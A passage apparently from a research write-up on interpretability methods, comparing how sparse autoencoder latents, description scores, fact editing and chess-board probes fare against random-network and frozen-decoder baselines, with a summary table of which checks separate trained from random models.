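The trained model's first layer contains little information about the board, but it still scored 0.52 on this test because many pieces were on their starting squares. Excluding those squares lowered the score to 0.01.

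For ordinary language, the same control gives a less clear result, because latents from random networks often have descriptions that score well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) first reported this across model sizes and layers in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the published version, they used several ways of randomising the weights and limited the claim to "many settings". The difference from chess makes sense, because a description can fit even a very simple pattern, but the model has to work out the position of a chess piece from the moves.

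| Check | Random comparison | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| People look for a pattern in the top ten | Random directions in BERT | No |
| Match with annotated image regions | Rotated units in AlexNet | Yes, with 80% fewer concepts |
| Description predicts when a latent is active | Soft-frozen decoder | Hardly |
| The same | Random network | Often not |
| One latent identifies a concept | Frozen decoder or encoder | Partly, with small gaps for the decoder |
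| Explained variance | Frozen decoder or encoder | Yes, but a high value doesn't show that the directions are right |
| Editing facts | Frozen decoder | Yes at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hardly at the other two sites |
| The same | Soft-frozen decoder | No |
| A few latents reproduce a specified change in GPT-2 | Frozen decoder | Yes |
| Description fits the effect on generated text | Randomly initialised autoencoder | Yes, on average |
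| Latents reconstruct a chess board | Random network | Yes, if starting squares are left out |
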